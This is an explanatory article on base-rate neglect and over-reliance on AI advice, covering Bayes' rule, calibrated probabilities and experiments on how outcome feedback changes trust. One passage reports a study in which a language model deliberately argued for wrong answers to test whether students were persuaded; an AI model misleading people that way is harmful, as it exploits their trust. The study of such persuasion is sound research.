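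## How does base-rate neglect show up when an AI system gives advice?

An AI system that is right 90% of the time can still be wrong about most of the cases it flags if the outcome it looks for is rare. Someone who takes the 90% as the chance that a particular flag is right is neglecting the base rate. Some researchers have proposed that this error is why people trust AI systems too much. There is little direct evidence for this so far, and two large experiments found that people gave the AI's advice too little weight.

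### How often is a positive call right?

Suppose an AI system examines 1,000 cases, of which 50 are positive, so the base rate is 5%. The system is right on 90% of the positive cases and 90% of the negative ones. It flags 45 of the 50 positive cases and 95 of the 950 negative ones. Only 45 of the 140 cases it flags are positive, or 32%. Of the 860 cases it doesn't flag, 855 are negative, or more than 99%.

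Statisticians call the first figure the positive predictive value and the second the negative predictive value. Both change with the base rate, even if the system stays the same:

| Base rate | Positive calls that are right | Negative calls that are right | All calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% | 99.4% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 97% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
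| 95% | 99.4% | 32% | 90% |

The system is 90% accurate in every row, but a particular call has a 90% chance of being right only when half the cases are positive. A positive call has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is above 10%.

A prediction that is probably wrong can still be useful. If an AI system's warning raises the estimate of a patient's risk from 5% to 32%, that may justify another test but not surgery.

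Base-rate neglect also differs from trusting machines too much in general. At a base rate of 5%, someone who ignores the base rate is 90% confident in both positive and negative calls, so they trust positive calls far too much and negative calls slightly too little. An experimenter could detect this neglect by comparing groups given different base rates, as in the lawyer-engineer experiment. If the base rate falls from 50% to 5% and the system's error rates stay the same, people's confidence in a positive call should fall from 90% to 32%.

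### Is over-reliance a form of base-rate neglect?

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's suggestions with too little checking. Researchers have usually put it down to complacency or misplaced trust. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, propose that it is often base-rate neglect. They treat the AI's suggestion as a piece of evidence and write Bayes' rule with two figures that developers commonly measure, the recall (another name for the true positive rate) and the false positive rate:

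chance that a positive call is right = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

They describe two possible mistakes. People may start from even odds, or they may mistake the system's recall for the chance that its call is right, which is the inverse fallacy. Both mistakes give 90% for the system above, just as both gave 80% in the taxicab problem. An experiment can therefore tell them apart only if the system's two error rates differ.

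The proposal is appealing partly because it could apply where nobody knows the right answer. If a court never learns whether a defendant was guilty, researchers can't use the usual measure, which is to count the wrong suggestions that people accept. They could still check whether people combined the suggestion with what they already knew.

The first paper contains no new data. In a second paper, *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment on forensic decisions. They conclude that biased reasoning may lead to over-reliance in some cases and not others, rather than being a stable tendency of particular people. This fits the results from the taxicab and urn problems, where many people neglected the base rate in one but not the other.

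But the pattern is weak evidence for base-rate neglect. People who follow an AI only when they feel unsure, or only when a case looks difficult, would also over-rely on it in some cases and not others. To separate these explanations, a study would have to show that people's trust in a suggestion doesn't change when the base rate does.

It is also unclear whether people in such tasks are neglecting a base rate. Mikhaylova and colleagues have designed an interface in which a person reads the case and estimates a probability before seeing the AI's suggestion. The system then uses that estimate as the prior, calculates the posterior probability and shows the person how a different prior would change it. But an estimate made after reading the case already mixes the base rate with the evidence. Someone who abandons that estimate when the AI disagrees is giving too little weight to their own opinion,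 and the base rate is only one part of that opinion.

The interface would also carry over any base-rate neglect in a person's first estimate. The defendant in the first section had a 27% risk of rearrest, but someone who ignored the base rate would estimate 75%. Suppose an AI then predicts rearrest, and its prediction is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The correct probability is 77%, but the interface would calculate 96% from the mistaken estimate. Telling people the base rate before they make their first estimate could prevent this.

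Mikhaylova and colleagues point out that many experimenters ask people how confident they are in their decision, but confidence is not the same as the probability of the outcome. People who learn that the evidence is unreliable often become less confident in their prediction without moving it towards the base rate.

The second paper also suggests that making an AI more accurate could worsen over-reliance. Suppose the base rate is 5% and someone accepts positive calls only from systems that are at least 85% accurate. They reject all positive calls from a system that is right on 80% of positive and 80% of negative cases. If the system improves to 90% on both, they accept every positive call, although 68% of them are wrong. The problem shrinks with further improvement. At 99% accuracy, 84% of positive calls are right, so treating each one as 99% likely to be right is a much smaller error.

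### Colds, influenza and dengue

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested how people's base-rate neglect interacts with an AI system's own errors about how common things are. They asked 46 people in the United Kingdom to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from ten symptoms that did not clearly point to any one disease.

Participants read that colds were the most prevalent human disease, that influenza was common and that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. The researchers described prevalence in words to try to spare people any arithmetic. For each patient, participants chose a disease, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. They did this 60 times with each of two AI models, in random order.

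The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of patients with each disease. About 90% of the patients in the other model's training data had dengue. This second model correctly diagnosed 95% of its training cases but only 73% of a separate test set, because it diagnosed dengue too often. The first model correctly diagnosed 82% of the test set. Participants couldn't see this difference, because the researchers had chosen cases so that each model's advice was wrong half the time.

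We can use the study's odds ratios to work out how often participants chose each disease, holding the number of earlier cases constant.

| | Cold | Influenza | Dengue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced model, before advice | 39% | 37% | 25% |
| Balanced model, after advice | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| Dengue-heavy model, before advice | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| Dengue-heavy model, after advice | 31% | 35% | 34% |

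Before receiving advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold but chose influenza about as often as a cold. Von Felten and colleagues therefore found base-rate neglect only in the comparison between influenza and colds.

Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of answering dengue instead of a cold by 21%, while advice from the dengue-heavy model raised them by 58%. The odds were therefore multiplied by twice as much with the dengue-heavy model as with the balanced one (1.58 / 0.79), which is the doubling the researchers report. Over the 60 cases, participants using the dengue-heavy model also became more likely to choose dengue before they saw its advice, while those using the balanced model became less likely to. The researchers conclude that biased advice amplified base-rate neglect and that balanced advice reduced it.

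There is reasonable evidence that advice has an effect, but the regression treats 11,040 answers from 46 people as independent, so the results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

### Was it neglect?

The cases participants saw did not follow the prevalence they had read about. The balanced condition had an even spread of diseases, and the other condition over-sampled dengue. Whether people neglected the base rate depends on which one we use:

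| Standard | Expected share of dengue | What 25% before advice would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who treats all three diseases as equally common | 33% | Some use of the base rate |
| The prevalence participants read about | Almost 0% | Severe neglect |
| The cases in the balanced condition | 33% | Too few dengue answers |

The researchers used the first standard, which can detect complete neglect but not partial neglect. Under the second standard, participants neglected the base rate badly from the start, because someone who believed that dengue was extremely rare would hardly ever have chosen it from vague symptoms. But that person would also have been wrong about every patient with dengue, and could not have known that the experiment included so many.

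Dengue answers may also have risen because participants saw the AI diagnose dengue repeatedly and reasonably concluded that the patients came from an outbreak. The procedure that von Felten and colleagues describe does not include telling participants the true diagnoses, so the AI's advice was their main clue to which diseases were common among these patients. Participants who reasoned this way would have been learning a new base rate from a biased source, which is different from giving a known base rate too little weight.

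The balanced model also misrepresented prevalence. A model trained on equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue treats the three as equally common, so in a European clinic it would diagnose dengue far too often. Treating the possible outcomes as equally likely is one of the two mistakes that Mikhaylova and colleagues attribute to people. It is therefore surprising that the model's advice moved participants towards colds, and it can't have done so by giving them accurate information about how common colds are.

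Participants also ignored much of the dengue-heavy model's correct advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced model. Von Felten and colleagues describe this as too little reliance, and suggest that participants noticed the model's bias and stopped trusting it. But if participants believed the base rate they had read for dengue, they were right to reject most dengue diagnoses, even though this counts as a mistake when reliance is measured against the true diagnoses.

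A clearer test would use cases that match the stated prevalence, or tell participants how common each disease is among the cases they will see. It would also analyse participants' probability estimates. Von Felten and colleagues asked for these before and after the advice, but in their paper they analyse only which disease participants chose.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed the economist Alex Moehring about an experiment he ran with Nikhil Agarwal and two colleagues. They gave more than 225 radiologists an AI tool trained on about 250,000 X-rays. The tool alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average.

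The radiologists moved their assessments towards the tool's. Its confident assessments made them more accurate, particularly when the tool indicated that a patient did not have the condition. Its uncertain assessments made them less accurate than they were without it. The economists attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the tool's assessment too little weight, which the economists call automation neglect, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray.

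Neither error is base-rate neglect. To see the difference, suppose that 5% of patients have a condition, the AI's positive call has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the radiologist's own reading has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two are independent for patients with the condition and for patients without it, we can multiply everything together:

| What the radiologist does | Posterior odds | Probability |
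|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything correctly | 1/19 × 9 × 3 | 59% |
| Ignores the base rate | 1 × 9 × 3 | 96% |
| Gives the AI half its proper weight | 1/19 × 3 × 3 | 32% |
| Gives their own reading twice its proper weight | 1/19 × 9 × 9 | 81% |

Here, ignoring the base rate makes the estimate much too high, while giving the AI's advice too little weight makes it too low. Someone who did both could end up near the correct answer by accident.

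Treating overlapping evidence as independent is a separate problem, which can occur even when each piece of evidence is weighted correctly. Suppose the AI and the radiologist have detected the same shadow, and the radiologist has seen nothing that the AI missed. The correct odds are then 1/19 × 9, a probability of 32%, and multiplying by 3 as well would count the shadow twice. The first row of the table would be wrong in this case.

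This could help explain why uncertain advice did harm. A shadow with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises the probability from 5% to 50%. A radiologist who has already reached 50% learns nothing new from an AI's estimate of 50% based on the same shadow. But if they treat that estimate as new evidence, they multiply the odds by 19 again and arrive at 95%.

Kovach and colleagues found automation neglect in their own experiment too, in which people judged ages from photographs. This is compatible with their result in the previous section, where an "over 21" recommendation moved people from 2.5% to 32%, much further than the advice seemed to justify. People can give too little weight to both the advice and their starting estimate, so a large change after advice does not prove that they gave the advice too much weight. For example, someone who gave the advice a weight of 0.5 and the starting estimate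 a weight of 0.35 would also go from 2.5% to about 32%.

### When the AI's probability already includes the base rate

So far, the AI has mostly given a yes or a no. Many systems instead give a probability, and someone who has learned to account for base rates can then make the opposite mistake and count the base rate twice.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, set out the correct calculation. If an AI's probability x is calibrated for the cases at hand, and the person's own evidence is independent of the AI's for both positive and negative cases, then

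posterior odds = x / (1 − x) × likelihood ratio of the person's own evidence

The base rate does not appear because the AI's probability, x, already contains it and takes the place of the prior. An AI that knows nothing about a particular case should report the base rate, and one that knows more should move up or down from there.

In the example with a base rate of 5%, a calibrated AI might report a probability of 32%, which already reflects the base rate. A radiologist whose own reading has a likelihood ratio of 3 should convert the 32% to odds of 0.474 and multiply by 3, which gives a probability of 59%. If the radiologist then thinks "but only 5% of patients have this" and multiplies by the base-rate odds of 1/19 again, the answer falls to 7%.

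Whether the base rate still needs to be added depends on what the AI's number means.

| What the person sees | Does it include the base rate? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A positive call, with the recall and false positive rate | No | Combine the call with the base rate |
| A positive call, and the share of such calls that are right | Yes | Start from that share |
| A probability calibrated for these cases | Yes | Start from the probability |
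| A probability calibrated for cases with a different base rate | Yes, but the wrong one | Replace the old base rate with the new one |
| "90% accurate" or "90% confident", with no explanation | Unclear | Find out what the number means |

The fourth row is common in practice, because developers often train a model in one place and use it in another, or change the mix of cases in its training data. If positive cases look the same in both places, and so do negative cases, the correction is

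new odds = reported odds × new prior odds / old prior odds

Suppose a model calibrated on data with 50% positive cases gives a patient a 90% probability, but the hospital using it has a base rate of 5%. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/19, or 0.474, which is a probability of 32%. This correction is needed because the model was calibrated at a different base rate. If it had been calibrated in the hospital itself, its 90% would already reflect the 5% base rate, and correcting for it would count it twice.

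The correction also shows that a model can report a high probability of disease when a patient's symptoms provide little evidence for it. About 90% of patients in von Felten and colleagues' dengue-heavy training data had dengue. If a model calibrated to those data gave a patient a 90% chance of dengue, the patient's symptoms would have barely changed the estimate from that base rate.

A calibrated probability also makes base-rate neglect harder to measure. If the radiologist gives the AI's 32% half its proper weight, they also give half weight to the 5% base rate it includes. Their odds are then √0.474 × 3, or about 2.06, which is a probability of 67%. This is above the correct 59%, whereas giving half weight to the AI's evidence alone produced an estimate of 32%. When an outcome is rare, people who distrust a calibrated probability can therefore overestimate the risk. To separate the two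 errors, researchers have to give the base rate and the AI's evidence separate weights in an extended version of Grether's regression.

### What people do with a calibrated probability

Agarwal and colleagues tested this kind of advice with 1,501 Americans, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI, GPT-4o, gave a calibrated probability for every statement. Participants learned that it was calibrated and answered questions to check that they had understood. They also knew that 65.4% of the statements in the database were true. They could search the internet and earned more for accurate answers.

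People were right about 73.5% of the statements, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They did better than the AI when its probability was close to 50%, and at 50% they were right 62% of the time. But when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. Moehring told Krass that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true.

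The main cause was participants' overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements they gave a 0% chance of being true, 29% were true, and of those they gave a 100% chance, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but too much to their own information. Radiologists made the opposite mistake. Moehring suggests that they learn how far to trust their own reading because they spend so much time judging X-rays.

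Overlapping evidence was probably a smaller problem for the fact-checkers. Without advice, their assessments correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), perhaps because they could look things up and the AI could not.

In a second stage, Agarwal and colleagues compared several ways of using the AI:

| Who decides, and what people see | Statements judged correctly |
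|---|---|
| People decide, seeing only the average probability of 65% | 68.9% |
| People decide, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide, seeing one of three averages (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest without its individual probabilities | 74.7% |

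In the first row, people saw the base rate presented as the AI's assessment of every statement. Their own information raised their score 3.5 percentage points above what they would have got by always answering "true".

The three averages in the third row are the shares of true statements among those the AI gave low, middling and high probabilities. They worked about as well as the exact figures. This suggests that an adviser can use a few categories without losing much if it tells people how often statements in each category are true, because a label such as "likely true" would leave them to guess.

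The best results came from letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about. This advantage may be specific to the task and the AI system. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would be negligibly better than the AI alone.

The experiment was not designed to measure base-rate neglect. The AI's probability already included the base rate, and that rate, 65%, is close enough to one half that ignoring it would do limited harm. The results show that an adviser can spare people the calculation they often get wrong in the taxicab and mammography problems. People still have to decide how much to trust the adviser's answer when they disagree with it, and at least 7.7% of the mistakes they made with the AI's full probabilities came from combining the information badly.

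## What does outcome feedback do to an experiment with AI advice?

Outcome feedback can help people judge how far to trust an AI system, but it makes an experiment harder to interpret. People who see the true outcome after each case learn about the base rate, the evidence, the AI and their own judgement at the same time. A change in how often they follow the AI therefore doesn't show that they have become better at using base rates.

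### What can people learn from one outcome?

Suppose a participant reads a defendant's file and estimates a 30% risk of rearrest. The AI predicts rearrest, so the participant raises the estimate to 60%, and then learns that police did not rearrest the defendant. The participant could draw any of these conclusions:

- Rearrest is less common than they had assumed.
- The details that made this defendant seem risky are weak evidence.
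- Their first estimate was better than their revised one.
- The AI raises false alarms.

Each conclusion would lead to a lower estimate the next time the AI predicts rearrest, but only the first is about the base rate.

People can also reach the right answer without learning the base rate. The AI in the previous section was right on 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones, but only 32% of its positive calls were right because the base rate was 5%. Someone who sees enough outcomes can learn the 32% directly. An experimenter could test whether they also understand the role of the base rate by announcing a new group in which half the cases are positive and the AI's error rates are the same. People who combine the base rate with the AI's call should now estimate a 90% chance that a positive call is right, while people who have only learned how often past calls were right will stay near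 32%.

Feedback can greatly change how much people rely on AI advice, even when the task doesn't involve base rates. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed two-choice questions about physics, logic and probability with a language model, GPT-4.5. In the third experiment, with 420 participants, the model argued for either the right answer to all of the first four questions or the wrong answer to all four. The experimenters randomly assigned some students to learn the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, the model always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with confidence.

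| Model's record on the first four questions | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

These figures are for students who had a conversation with the model. After four questions, they could tell a good adviser from a bad one only if they had received feedback; without it, the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance. Feedback also made students more likely to accept a wrong answer from a model that had been right until then. Accepting that answer was reasonable given the model's record, but an experimenter who looked only at the fifth question could mistake it for blind trust.

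### Do people and AI do better together when they get feedback?

Few experiments have tested what outcome feedback does when people get advice from an AI. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help and listed six papers that gave outcome feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) put this at 6 of the survey's 124 studies, or 5%.

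Berger and colleagues also reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Ten of the 74 had conditions with outcome feedback, but none randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

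In the table, Hedges' g is the difference in performance between people with AI and whichever does better alone, the people or the AI, measured in standard deviations. A positive value means that the combination did better. Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true average, according to the statistical model.

| Studies | Feedback | Estimates | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
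| All | Yes | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All | No | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With AI explanations | Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With AI explanations | No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The estimated advantage of feedback was 0.34 across all studies (interval −0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 in studies with explanations (interval 0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use outcomes to check whether the AI is reliable.

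This compares different studies, so something other than feedback could explain the result. The ten studies with feedback included tasks such as screening baggage, sorting recycling and predicting basketball games. Experimenters may be more likely to give feedback in tasks where people can learn something from it, or where people and the AI are good at different cases. When Berger and colleagues added the other study characteristics from the original meta-analysis to their model, the results were still in the same direction, but differences that nobody recorded could still explain them.

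The comparison could also understate what people can learn, because most studies report only average performance over all cases, including the early ones. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data from three studies, in which people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

Many experiments with feedback cannot measure its effect because everyone receives it. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw how uncertain it was. Those who saw the uncertainty made more accurate decisions. Everyone learned after each of 40 cases whether they had been right, so the comparison between displays is fair. But the experiment cannot show whether the uncertainty display would also help people who never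 see outcomes, as often happens in practice.

### Feedback on speed dates

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, randomised whether participants received outcome feedback in two online experiments with 1,511 participants. Participants read about 12 couples who had met at a speed-dating event, the first two for practice, and estimated the probability that each couple would want a second date. They then went through the same couples again, saw an AI's estimate for each one and could revise their own. After each revision, some participants learned the actual outcome. Some also saw explanations of the AI's estimates.

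Ahn and colleagues measured trust by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who starts at 60%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and moves to 50% has a weight of 0.5. Moving to 40% gives a weight of 1. A weight above 1 means the person went past the AI's estimate, which Ahn and colleagues call overshooting. A weight below 0 means the person moved away from the estimate.

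Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Accuracy improved much less, with the average error falling by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, where the change could easily have been due to chance. Ahn and colleagues link the small gain in accuracy to more extreme reactions. With feedback, overshooting the AI's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3% of revisions, and moving away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. They treat overshooting as too much trust in the AI and moving away as too little.

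Both could instead come from learning the base rate. In the full speed-dating data, about 18% of couples wanted a second date, but Ahn and colleagues trained the AI on equal numbers of couples who did and did not. If the 12 couples in the experiment resembled the full data, the AI's estimates were too high on average, and participants who received feedback could have noticed this.

If the AI gives a couple a 40% chance and the base rate is 18%, the right estimate would be about 13%, using the correction from the previous section. Two participants could both move to this correct estimate and have very different weights of advice. One who started at 60% would have a weight of about 2.4 and seem to trust the AI far too much, while one who started at 20% would have a weight of −0.35 and seem to distrust it.

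Participants made all their first estimates before they saw any outcomes, so anything they learned about the base rate could affect only their revisions. Researchers who use the weight of advice to measure trust would then mistake this learning for a change in trust. This explanation is untested, and participants may instead have started giving more extreme estimates after seeing that every outcome was a yes or a no. An experimenter could test the explanation by asking participants how many of the next ten couples they expect to want a second date.

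The results for accuracy also depend on how we measure it. Ahn and colleagues mainly used the distance between the final estimate and the outcome, which rewards extreme estimates (see the first section). They report similar results with squared error, which they also used to set participants' pay.

### How should people react when the AI is wrong?

Ahn and colleagues found that feedback usually increased trust in the AI from one couple to the next, but reduced it when participants had moved towards the AI's estimate and then learned that their own first estimate had been closer to the truth. These participants gave the AI's next estimate less weight, and their own next estimate tended to be less accurate. Participants without feedback showed no such loss of trust, since they could not know that the advice had hurt them.

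One mistake is weak evidence against an AI with a good record. Suppose a participant has seen it make 16 correct yes-or-no predictions out of 20. Another mistake lowers its observed accuracy only from 80% to 76% (16 out of 21). Someone who has seen only two predictions, one right and one wrong, has more reason to change their mind, because another mistake lowers the observed accuracy from 50% to 33%. A researcher therefore needs to know how much evidence a participant already had to judge whether their reaction is excessive.

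When the AI gives probabilities, a single outcome can't show that it was wrong. A participant can judge its calibration only by seeing the outcomes for many couples with similar estimates.

### How many outcomes are enough?

Even people with perfect memory need many cases to learn about a rare outcome. At a base rate of 11%, about one in five participants would see no rearrests in a training block of 14 randomly chosen defendants (0.89^14 ≈ 20%). Each participant would need 26 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

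We can measure the precision of what participants see by its standard error, which is the typical distance between the share in a sample and the true share. For a base rate p and n cases, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.11 and n = 50, this is 4.4 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take almost 1,000 cases.

The base rate is one of the easier things to learn from outcome feedback because every case provides information about it. The table uses the criminal record from the first section and adds an AI that is right on 90% of defendants who are rearrested and 90% of those who are not. The standard errors in the last two rows are approximate because the number of relevant cases varies between samples.

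| What the participant wants to know | True value | Relevant cases in 50 | Standard error after 50 cases | Standard error after 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common rearrest is | 11% | 50 | 4 points | 2 points |
| How often the AI is right | 90% | 50 | 4 points | 2 points |
| How risky defendants with the record are | 27% | 12 | 13 points | 6 points |
| How often the AI's positive calls are right | 53% | 9 | 16 points | 8 points |

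Base-rate neglect harms judgement most in the last row, because a person who ignores the base rate would trust these calls 90% of the time. This row also takes the longest to learn. In a study with 30 cases, the typical length in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, a participant would see only five or six positive calls and could easily find that most of them were right or that most were wrong.

### A benchmark that moves

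Feedback also changes what counts as a good answer. Suppose nobody tells participants the base rate, and an ideal reasoner begins by treating every base rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After seeing k rearrests among n defendants, the reasoner estimates the base rate as (k + 1) / (n + 2). The next defendant has the criminal record, which the reasoner knows has a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Outcomes seen so far | Estimated base rate | Best estimate for a defendant with the record |
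|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| 14 defendants, no rearrests | 6% | 17% |
| 14 defendants, two rearrests | 19% | 41% |
| 50 defendants, five rearrests | 12% | 28% |
| Base rate known exactly | 11% | 27% |

The 75% in the first row is the answer we earlier called complete base-rate neglect, but it is a reasonable starting estimate for someone who has no information about the base rate. The second and third rows show that two participants in the same condition, who have seen the same number of outcomes, can have good reason to give very different estimates. Researchers who compare both estimates with 27% will find errors that are due only to which outcomes the participants happened to see. A fair benchmark has to use the outcomes each participant had seen when they gave each answer.

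Outcome feedback can also change how much an AI helps. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on violent rearrest, people working without an AI were right 60% of the time without feedback and 83% with it. Suppose that people with an AI's advice would be right 85% of the time, with or without feedback. The AI would then add 25 percentage points without feedback but only two with it, because people who see outcomes can learn much of what the AI would have told them. An experimenter who reported either figure as "the benefit of AI advice" would also need to say whether participants received feedback.

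### Judgements that change during the study

Outcome feedback is only one reason that people's use of an AI changes over time. People may also get used to accepting its advice or grow tired of its alerts. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance and found that only 51 (19%) addressed such changes.

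The problem is most serious when each person gets AI advice on some randomly chosen cases and not on others. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice and is right 80% of the time. If people used it for every case, they would gradually become 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In a trial that shows the advice for only half of the cases, they would have half as much exposure and become only 10 points more likely to agree. Agreeing with this AI instead of disagreeing raises the chance of being right from 20% to 80%, so the missing 10 points of agreement would make the trial understate the AI's long-run benefit by 6 percentage points of accuracy.

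The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi describe people who see an AI's mistakes and gradually stop listening to it, which can happen only if they learn the outcomes quickly. A trial that shows the advice for half of the cases would overstate the benefit of an AI that is right more often than not, because people who saw its advice for every case would stop listening sooner.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the changes separately. The table uses invented accuracy figures for the 40th case in a study.

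| Experience before the 40th case | Help on the 40th case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | No | 60% |
| Never had the AI | Yes | 70% |
| Always had the AI | Yes | 66% |
| Always had the AI | No | 57% |

Here the immediate effect of the AI is a gain of 10 points. Habituation, the effect of having used it before, is a loss of 4 points, so the overall effect of using it throughout is a gain of 6. The skilling effect is −3, because people who lose the AI do worse than people who never had it.

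To estimate all of these, some people must have the AI throughout, some must never have it, and others must gain or lose it at different times. This design needs many participants. In one simulation, constant use made people up to 20 points more likely to agree with the AI. The design then estimated the overall effect better than case-by-case randomisation only if there were at least about 175 decision-makers. When the change was 10 points, it needed about 833 decision-makers to do better.

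The design shows that earlier use of the AI changed people's decisions, but not why. If everyone also sees outcomes, the effect of habituation includes whatever people learn about the AI by comparing its advice with those outcomes. To isolate the effect of feedback, an experimenter has to vary it too.

### When outcomes come late or never

Most experiments with feedback show the outcome within seconds, and Jones and colleagues point out that this may be unusual outside the laboratory. Someone who takes an AI's advice on diet or investments may wait years for the result. A failed job application could have many causes besides bad advice. Some questions, such as those about history or politics, may never have a decisive answer.

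Delay can also distort the base rate that people see. Police can rearrest a defendant within days of release, but nobody can confirm that a defendant has gone two years without rearrest until the two years are over. In the first months after a court adopts an AI system, every final outcome that a judge could learn would be a rearrest. A judge who learned from those outcomes, the way participants in an experiment learn from feedback, would greatly overestimate the base rate.

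Learning from a late outcome is also harder when several decisions contributed to it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had people play a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players divided their aircraft between the two tasks once a minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score at the end. After a bad result, they often changed decisions that had little to do with the failure, and blamed the wrong adviser. The analysis covered only 26 people, too few to estimate reliably how common such mistakes are, but it shows a difficulty that experiments with immediate feedback remove.

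An experiment with immediate feedback therefore measures what people can learn under good conditions. Its results may apply to a radiologist who soon receives biopsy results, but they are a poor guide to how a judge will use a risk score.

### Which designs keep the benefits?

One option is to give outcome feedback only before the AI's advice begins, as Fogliato and colleagues did with their 14 opening cases. Participants can then learn about the base rate and the evidence without seeing outcomes that would reveal how accurate the AI is. The benchmark also stops changing once the feedback ends. But participants still learn how accurate they are themselves, and someone who got half of the opening cases wrong may follow the AI because they have lost confidence in their own judgement.

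The opening block also has to be long enough for participants to see a share of rearrests close to the base rate. If the base rate is 11%, it takes about 150 cases for 95% of participants to see a share within 5 percentage points of it. At 10 seconds per case, the median pace in Fogliato and colleagues' study, 150 cases would take 25 minutes.

Summaries are faster than feedback after each case, and they can draw on many more cases, which gives every participant the same precise information. They also let an experimenter teach only the base rate ("police rearrested 110 of the last 1,000 defendants") or only the AI's overall accuracy ("the AI was right about 900 of the last 1,000 defendants"). With feedback on a single yes-or-no case, people who learn that the AI was wrong can also work out the outcome.

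A table of the AI's calls and the true outcomes reveals much more, including how often positive calls are right. Participants no longer need to combine the base rate with the AI's accuracy, so the experiment can't test that ability. Esponda and colleagues' running summary helped people for much the same reason. Summaries may be less convincing than a series of outcomes that contradict what a person expected.

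Kovach and colleagues had participants judge ages from photographs without feedback. They suggest that future researchers could tell different groups of participants the true ages, the AI's accuracy, or the accuracy of both the AI and their own first judgements. Comparing these groups would show whether people learn how reliable the AI is, learn how reliable they are themselves, or keep using the same rule of thumb.

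Of these designs, only the one that randomises feedback can measure the effect of feedback directly. The simplest version has four groups, one for each combination of advice or no advice from an AI and feedback or no feedback. But estimating how feedback changes the effect of advice takes a large sample. If 400 people are enough to detect that advice raises accuracy by 5 points, it takes about 1,600 to detect a 5-point difference in that effect between people who get feedback and people who don't.

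Randomly assigning feedback shows only that it changed people's decisions. To find out what they learned, an experimenter would have to ask them at the end how common the outcome is, how often the AI is right and how often they were right themselves. A final set of cases with a new, stated base rate could then test whether they know how to use a base rate.

### Can AI predictions replace true outcomes?

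When true outcomes arrive late, an experimenter could show people an AI's predictions instead. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tests a version of this idea with 300 people without medical training. They judged the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, which is an immature cell. Too many blasts can be a sign of cancer.

After studying 40 labelled examples, participants went through three phases:

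1. They judged 100 cells and saw the true type after each one.
2. They judged another 100 cells and saw an AI's prediction after each one instead of the true type.
3. They judged 180 cells with no feedback and no AI, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score.

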